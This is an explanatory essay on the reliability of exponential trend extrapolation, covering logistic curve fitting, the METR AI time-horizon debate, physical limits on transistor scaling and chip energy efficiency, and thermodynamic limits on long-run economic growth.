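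The two laws also imply different policies. Under Wright's law, a government can make a technology cheaper sooner by paying for more of it, whereas under Moore's law it can just wait. The hindcasts can't show which law is right, partly because lower prices may cause higher sales, rather than the reverse. Lafond and colleagues also cite technologies that improved greatly with little production.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

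Both laws assume that improvement never levels off. A logistic curve eventually levels off, but an exponential can fit the same data for most of the logistic curve's rise. In the table below, the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,024, reaches its midpoint in year 20, and at first doubles every two years. The exponential starts slightly higher and doubles every 2.14 years.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Exponential compared with logistic |
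|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 11% higher |
| 6 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 2% lower |
| 12 | 60 | 54 | 10% lower |
| 18 | 341 | 378 | 11% higher |
| 20 | 512 | 722 | 41% higher |
| 24 | 819 | 2,640 | 3.2 times as high |
| 30 | 993 | 18,400 | 19 times as high |

The two curves stay within about 11% of each other for 18 years, while the quantity grows more than 300-fold. Twelve years later, one has almost stopped rising and the other is 19 times as high. Measurement errors can easily be as large as the early 11% gap. The published transistor count of Intel's 8086, for example, is 48% too high.

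*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why better curve-fitting doesn't solve the problem. Early data show a lot about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling, because whatever will slow growth has hardly begun to act. If nothing slows growth until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, even perfect data from before that point are useless for estimating the ceiling.

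Forecasters who fit logistic curves tend to predict that growth will slow soon. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970, but he also predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. World production kept rising, and later forecasters repeatedly announced that the peak was near. A paper published in July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

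The same problem affects a recent dispute about AI. METR's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR had found that this horizon doubled every seven months from 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its midpoint on 6 June 2025. A second version, with separate curves for a model's basic abilities and its trained reasoning, put the midpoint for reasoning exactly a year later. They offered these results as evidence that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast of their own.

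The slowdown had not appeared by early 2026. When a METR researcher made forecasts on 14 January, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. A month later, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), the researcher called the forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

### Do all exponentials end as S-curves?

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis starts from the idea that natural growth follows a logistic curve, because it depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room is left. By the time the curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its early growth is 15% above it. Modis considers this the point at which the difference becomes clear, and concludes that a trend that still looks exponential at that point has about a sevenfold rise left.

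Growth that still looks exponential could be at 13% of its ceiling or at 0.001%. To rule out the lower figures, Modis argues that a process below about 10% of its final size can't yet have a serious effect on society. The argument rests on an analogy with young trees and animals, which often die early. It has not worked well for chips. Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise at most eightfold from its level around 2012, but the transistor count of Nvidia's largest single-die graphics chip grew about 13-fold between 2014 and 2025.

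Modis's population estimates show how much a logistic forecast can depend on the period it is fitted to. A curve fitted to the years 0 to 2000 levels off at 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), a curve fitted to data since 1950 reaches about 9 billion by 2040. The first curve's ceiling is almost 200 times as high as the second's.

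Modis has also applied the method to technological change as a whole, using lists of historical milestones. An earlier article, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, checked a 2002 forecast that change would soon stop accelerating. Continued exponential acceleration would have brought major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis saw none. The logistic curve put the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances that included AI. The 2026 paper instead dates the AI milestone to 2023 and expects the next cluster around 2050. Because the forecaster also decides what counts as a milestone, a revision like this can hide a ten-year error.

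Modis is nevertheless right that no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever, but it is harder to say how long successive technologies can sustain such growth. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found six successive S-curves in the transistor density of Fairchild and Intel chips between 1959 and 2013. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then hardly changed for at least three. Tenfold growth every nine years is equivalent to doubling every 2.7 years, so six curves that each level off can together produce roughly exponential growth for half a century.

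Six curves need 18 adjustable constants, which would help them fit almost any series. But they still scored better than two curves on a standard test that penalises extra constants, and both scored much better than exponential growth at two successive rates. Burg and Ausubel linked several of the six curves to new techniques, such as silicon gates around 1971 and ultraviolet laser lithography in the 1990s.

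Modis replies that the small S-curves form a larger one, which must level off too. This is true of any series with a limit, but it doesn't help predict when growth will reach that limit. Ge and colleagues proved a related result for technologies that multiply one another's effects. If each technology follows an S-curve and the midpoints are spread out in time, the combined growth can look exponential for a long period, but it stops after the last technology levels off. Continued growth therefore depends on whether a new technology arrives in time, which a chart of past growth can't show.

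### Broken trends and famous ones

Processor clock speed did not keep growing at its early pace. Intel's 4004 ran at 740,000 cycles a second in 1971, and the company's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in late 2004. Speed had doubled twelve times in 33 years, or once every 2.7 years. At the same pace, processors in 2026 would run at about 1,100 billion cycles a second. The fastest desktop processors reach about 6 billion, because power density limited further increases.

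Aircraft speed grew more slowly but for longer. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, and in 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane set a record of 2,193, which still stands for jet aircraft. Between those dates, speed doubled about every 12 years. If that had continued, the record would now be around 41,000 miles an hour, faster than a spacecraft needs to escape the Earth's gravity. Passenger jets have cruised at roughly the same speed since the late 1950s, apart from Concorde, which airlines retired in 2003.

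Some trends have reversed. Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of building coal power plants fell for much of the twentieth century but began to rise around 1980. Electricity from new US nuclear plants became two to three times as expensive, and for several decades experts' cost forecasts were only about a third of the actual cost.

People talk about Moore's law more than about these trends because it lasted. Suppose 100 technologies start to improve exponentially, and each trend has an even chance of surviving any given decade. About three will survive for fifty years. Those three will be famous, and a writer who studies only them will conclude that exponential trends are very reliable, even though each has only an even chance of lasting another decade.

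Some trends have stronger causes than others, so a trend's long history is some evidence that it will last. Moore also published his forecast in advance, but others made such forecasts too. In 1964 Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted how many logic gates the industry would make a decade later, and his number was far too low, according to Burg and Ausubel.

Selection also affects the hindcasting studies. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, crude oil and US corn. They chose these using the complete series, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their error ranges therefore apply best to technologies that keep improving, and probably understate the risk for a technology whose future is unknown. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data come from published experience curves, which are not a representative sample.

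### What makes an extrapolation stronger

A trend is more trustworthy after many doublings, because errors in the data then matter less. If the first figure in a series is wrong by a factor of two, the total growth is wrong by one doubling. That error is small compared with the 27 doublings of transistor counts since 1971, but large compared with the growth in the time horizons of AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4, released in 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes, and growth from there to five hours is only about six doublings.

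The forecast should also be short compared with the record, both in years and in doublings. The 1960 population formula extended only a few decades ahead but predicted infinitely many doublings in that time.

Clock speeds also rose for a long time before levelling off, so a long record alone doesn't show that a trend will continue. It helps to know what causes the growth and whether those causes can continue. In 1975 Moore predicted that the yearly doubling of components per chip would slow to a doubling every two years, because one source of growth was nearly exhausted. Over ten years, doubling every year would have produced a 1,024-fold increase, and doubling every two years a 32-fold increase. Moore expected the change to take a few years, but the slower rate was a much better guide to the following decades.

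Growth that depends on rising inputs can last only as long as the inputs keep rising. Under Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production grows, and steady growth in transistor counts has required ever more researchers. Growth in AI training compute is more likely to slow for this reason, because most of it has come from higher spending, which can't grow faster than the world economy for long.

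Knowledge of what causes a trend can outweigh even a long record of it. Transistor density has doubled about every 2.7 years since 1971, so a simple extrapolation would make chips in 2028 about 2.2 times as dense as in 2025. TSMC's engineers, who know what their next process can do, plan for logic that is only 1.23 times as dense.

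## Physical limits on chips and on economic growth

Chip engineers already plan around physical limits they expect to reach within about fifteen years. The physical limits on world output are centuries or millennia away at present growth rates, and people disagree about how some of them apply to an economy.

### Why transistors are getting harder to shrink

Current flows through a part of the transistor called the channel. When engineers shorten the channel, the gate loses some control over this current, and more of it leaks through while the transistor is off. Chipmakers have responded by wrapping the gate around the channel, first on three sides and now on all four, and by making the channel thinner so that no part of it is far from the gate.

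But very thin silicon conducts poorly. Lammers, a writer for Semiconductor Digest, reports that Intel researchers made a transistor with a gate 6 nm long and a channel 3 nm thick. In thinner channels, electrons scattered off the surfaces, which reduced the current. Silicon's crystal pattern repeats every 0.54 nm, so a 3 nm channel is five or six repeats thick.

Transistors also leak current through quantum tunnelling, in which an electron passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb over. The chance of this rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. Electrons already tunnel through the insulation under the gate, and in a short enough channel they would tunnel from one end to the other even when the transistor was off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates of the smallest workable gate ranging from 0.5 to 3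 nm.

One way forward is to replace silicon with materials that still conduct well in layers only 0.7 nm thick. Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chip technology with the main manufacturers, reports in *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* that nobody has found a single such material that suits both types of transistor in a standard circuit, and that engineers still struggle to attach good electrical contacts.

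Shrinking a chip's wires is a separate problem, because making a wire narrower raises its resistance by more than it lowers its capacitance, so signals travel more slowly. The centres of neighbouring wires are as little as 22 nm apart on the newest chips, and imec expects 12 to 16 nm by the late 2030s.

The newest lithography machines also lower the reticle limit on die size. Today's standard machines shrink the mask pattern fourfold in both directions. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that the newest type, called High-NA, can print 8 nm features instead of 13 nm ones, but shrinks the pattern eightfold in one direction. With a mask of the same size, each exposure therefore covers half the area. A die as large as Nvidia's H100 would need two precisely joined exposures on the new machines.

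### The roadmap to 2038

The Tom's Hardware article *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* lists the dimensions imec expects. Designers build logic from standard blocks called cells. Gate spacing largely determines a cell's width, so multiplying gate spacing by cell height gives a rough measure of the cell's area.

| Process | Expected year | Gate spacing | Cell height | Spacing × height |
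|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,340 nm² |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,180 nm² |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,120 nm² |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,690 nm² |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² |

The area falls by a factor of 3.2 in twelve years, so density would double about every seven years. The step from N2 to A14 raises density by 22%, almost exactly what TSMC plans for its own processes. Closer gates account for less than a fifth of the doublings up to 2038, and shorter cells account for the rest.

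Imec expects chipmakers to shorten cells from about 2033 by stacking the two types of transistor on top of each other instead of side by side. Intel's experiments with stacking shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50%. But narrower channels carry less current, which slows the circuits, and stray capacitance slows them further. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations in which stacked circuits stayed as fast through three generations only with new improvements in each. Stacking also packs more heat into each square millimetre, which makes cooling harder.

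Earlier roadmaps are a reason for some caution about such dates. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, or IRDS (2016), forecast that dimensions would stop shrinking around 2024 and that chips would then be built upward. Gate spacing has indeed hardly changed lately, but cells are still getting shorter, and imec now expects that to continue beyond 2038.

### Landauer's bound

Computing also has a minimum energy cost, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A bit that may be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. This lowers the bit's entropy by k·ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which means that they absorb heat of at least

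k·T·ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Today's chips use far more energy per operation than Landauer's bound, the minimum needed to erase one bit. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates that Nvidia's Rubin performs about 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 4 × 10^−14 joules, 14 million times the bound. But Sharma warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a single operation erases many bits.

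A comparison per transistor switch is fairer. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second and draws 700 watts. If a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle, as Ho and colleagues assume is typical, the chip uses 4.8 × 10^−17 joules per switch, or about 17,000 times the bound. The gap is much larger if one counts only useful results. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares the energy a language model uses to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with the bound for the roughly 12 bits needed to specify it, and finds a 10^19-fold gap. Most of that gap comes from the amount of calculation behind each token, so better hardware alone couldn't close it.

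### How many doublings of efficiency remain

No ordinary chip could run at Landauer's bound, because random thermal motion would constantly flip its bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable switching needs between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules, or 10 to 350 times the bound. They then add the energy needed to charge the wires:

energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²

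Wires use about four times as much energy as transistors at the midpoints of their ranges. The capacitance of a given length of wire has hardly changed in fifteen years, so most energy savings would have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages.

Leakage still limits how far the voltage can fall. Eighty billion transistors of an older type would lose about 520 watts to leakage. Transistors with a gate on three sides cut this to about 0.01 watts, but leakage would matter again at very low voltages. Ho and colleagues therefore assume a voltage of at least 0.1 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

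Their central estimate is that ordinary chips can become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, which is 7.7 doublings. One standard deviation either way gives a range of 5.4 to 10 doublings. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.5 to 4 years, chips would reach the limit between 2041 and 2053 on the central estimate, and between the mid-2030s and the early 2060s on the wider range. The estimate depends on guesses about future wires and voltages, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the date. In 2016, *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* estimated that chips would reach Landauer's bound in 15 to 60 years, assuming that efficiency would double every 1.57 years. Efficiency has since grown more slowly than that.

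An efficiency limit would eventually cap price-performance too. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If such chips became free but no more efficient, computing power per dollar could rise only 11-fold. The 207-fold gain in efficiency would raise this to about 2,300-fold, or 11 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 1.7 years, that would take about 19 years, assuming that electricity prices stay the same.

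### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies only when a computer discards information. An ordinary AND gate does so, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A reversible computer keeps enough information to work backward. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that it can calculate an answer, copy it, and then undo every step, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. Physicists know of no minimum energy for reversible operations.

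Avoiding erasures saves energy but requires more memory or time. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, study a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. A computer that can store eight intermediate results can complete at most 128 steps without erasing any, and Bennett's method takes 2,187 operations to do so. Storing one more result doubles the maximum number of steps but nearly triples the number of operations. Each operation also wastes some energy unless it runs extremely slowly. The most energy-efficient schedule for a long calculation is therefore often a block of reversible steps followed by one erasure, repeated as needed. If an erasure uses less energy than a reversible step, erasing every time uses the least energy.

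Engineers have made some progress with adiabatic circuits, which charge and discharge wires gradually and return most of the energy to the power supply. About a dozen research programmes have made test chips, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). But *RENESIS* (2026) notes that when one of these circuits erases information, it loses about as much energy as ordinary switching does, far above Landauer's bound.

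Colder devices could get closer to the bound. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) describes a superconducting design that would use about seven times the bound. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes storing bits in electron spins at 4 K and calculates that improved devices could fall below the bound for erasure. Cooling alone doesn't save energy. The bound is 75 times lower at 4 K than at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator would raise total energy use 75-fold, and real ones use more. The potential saving comes from avoiding erasure, and these designs are still far from replacing a commercial processor.

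### More economies than atoms

The limits on world output are much looser. The essayist Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, asks what would happen if the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years. It would then be

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

times its present size. A high estimate of our galaxy's mass is 4.5 × 10^12 times that of the Sun, or 9 × 10^42 kg. A hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, has a mass of 1.67 × 10^−27 kg, so the galaxy contains at most about 5 × 10^69 atoms. Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Nobody could fetch more atoms from elsewhere in time, because even light couldn't leave the galaxy within 8,200 years.

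The result depends little on the number of atoms and far more on the growth rate. If the galaxy had a thousand times as many atoms, an economy growing at 2% a year would reach the limit only 350 years later. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20.

### Waste heat

Energy use would reach a limit sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. A hotter planet radiates more, so extra heat raises the temperature until the outflow matches the inflow. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, calculates the resulting temperature as

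T = ((961 + 0.1·e^(0.023·t)) / 4σ)^(1/4) + 33

Here t is the number of years since 2000. The 961 is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, in watts per square metre of its cross-section, and 0.1 is the heat from human energy use in 2000. The constant σ, 5.67 × 10^−8, links temperature to radiation, and the added 33 degrees account for the greenhouse effect. Energy use grows by 2.3% a year, close to its historical rate, so it increases tenfold every century.

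| Year | Human heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.01% | 15 °C |
| 2100 | 0.1% | 15 °C |
| 2200 | 1% | 16 °C |
| 2300 | 10% | 21 °C |
| 2400 | 104% | 65 °C |
| 2432 | 215% | 100 °C |

The effect stays small for two centuries, then becomes catastrophic within the next two. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, use results from more detailed climate models, in which oceans begin to cause runaway warming once heating rises by 10 to 21%. This brings the limit forward to about 300 years.

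The formula applies to fossil fuels, nuclear power and fusion. Solar panels on the ground add little heat because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But they can't collect more sunlight than reaches Earth, and energy use would also exceed that amount in just over 400 years. In Resilience's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, an economist asks whether technology could beam the heat away. The physicist replies that lasers and radio waves carry high-grade energy, whereas waste heat is what remains after people have used that energy. Moving industry into space would avoid the problem on Earth, but at the same growth rate people would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years.

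Murphy doesn't expect any of this to happen. The calculation shows that growth in energy use on Earth must stop within a few centuries, and Murphy thinks it will probably stop within decades as fossil fuels run down.

### Can value grow without more energy?

World output measures value, so it could in principle keep growing after energy use stops growing. Abbot and Malani illustrate this with an imaginary country that uses land to produce housing and entertainment. Taller buildings provide more housing on the same land, and television lets millions of people watch a show on one stage. People can also move their spending from housing to entertainment, which needs less land.

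Something similar has happened with energy. From 1965 to 2020, output per person grew by 1.73% a year and population by 1.54%, but output per unit of energy grew by 1.2%, so energy use grew by only 2.07%. If population stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at this rate, output per person could rise by 1.2% a year with no increase in energy use.

Murphy replies that efficiency has limits too. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Once such gains end, all growth has to come from activities that use almost no additional resources. If physical goods make up half of the economy when their production stops growing, and total output still grows tenfold per century, they will be 5% of output after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would be almost free, even though people need them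 to live. Murphy considers this absurd, since one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. If non-physical activities could never exceed 75% of the economy, total output could only double after physical growth stopped.

However, Murphy's percentages assume that relative prices stay the same. If the supply of energy is fixed while incomes rise, its price can rise as fast as incomes, so its share of spending stays constant while the economy grows. As with computing and labour, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (a different σ from the one in the heat formula). A fixed supply of energy sets an upper limit on output if σ is below 1, but not if σ equals 1, even though an economy without energy would still produce nothing. Murphy therefore can't prove his conclusion just by showing that energy is indispensable. He also needs σ to stay below 1 however rich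 people become.

Past data can't settle whether world output could keep growing if energy use stayed constant. Abbot and Malani find that land use grew by only 0.07% a year from 1960 to 2016, while output per unit of land grew by 3.85% a year. This shows that an economy can grow eightfold with a nearly fixed supply of an essential input. But people made land more productive partly by using fertiliser and machines, and nitrogen use grew by more than 4% a year. Using more energy to make up for limited land is easier than using new ideas to make up for limited energy, and world output has never grown for long while energy use stayed constant.

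Forecasts of when waste heat would stop growth are uncertain. In Abbot and Malani's model, the date depends on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The limit arrives in less than 100 years if β is 2.5 and never arrives if β is 0.9. The model assumes that output keeps growing at its historical rate, with extra energy making up for any shortfall in technology. Because energy accounts for only 2% of the model's output, making up for a 1% shortfall in productivity takes about 65% more energy. A real economy would almost certainly grow more slowly instead, so the earliest dates are better evidence that growth would slow than that Earth would overheat this century.

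Other economic models find that continued growth depends on certain conditions. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, find that 2% growth would reach a heat limit within a few centuries unless output comes to depend much less on energy use. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, find that growth can continue only if people deal with the waste heat.

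### Near and distant limits

These limits are easier to compare in doublings, because the number of doublings left doesn't depend on the growth rate. The last column assumes growth of 30% a year, which Davidson considered plausible by 2100.

| Limit | Doublings left | Time at recent rates | Time at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of ordinary chips | about 8, from the H100 | 19–31 years | 20 years |
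| Energy use that would boil Earth's surface water | 14, from 2000 | 430 years | 38 years |
| Energy use equal to the Sun's output | 44 | 1,300 years | 120 years |
| One present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy | 232 | 8,100 years | 610 years |

At recent growth rates, only the limits on chips are likely to take effect within decades. They could slow the growth of computing power considerably, but new designs might get around them, and computing is only one input to the economy. If economic growth sped up to 30% a year, waste heat would also limit growth on Earth within a few decades, unless output grew much faster than energy use.

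The limit on atoms does not constrain growth this century. At 2% a year, output would rise about sevenfold in 100 years, using fewer than 3 of the 232 doublings. At 30% a year, it would use 38. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky quotes a common response to the calculation: "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosive growth and collapse as possible futures, and the limit is compatible with all three.

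This reply is reasonable if the question is how fast the economy will grow by 2050, though it does not answer the claim that growth must end. Even if output follows a logistic curve, a ceiling 10^69 times present output would not measurably affect growth for thousands of years. Any change in the growth rate over the next few decades must have a more immediate cause, such as the supply of researchers, the price of energy or the automation of work.
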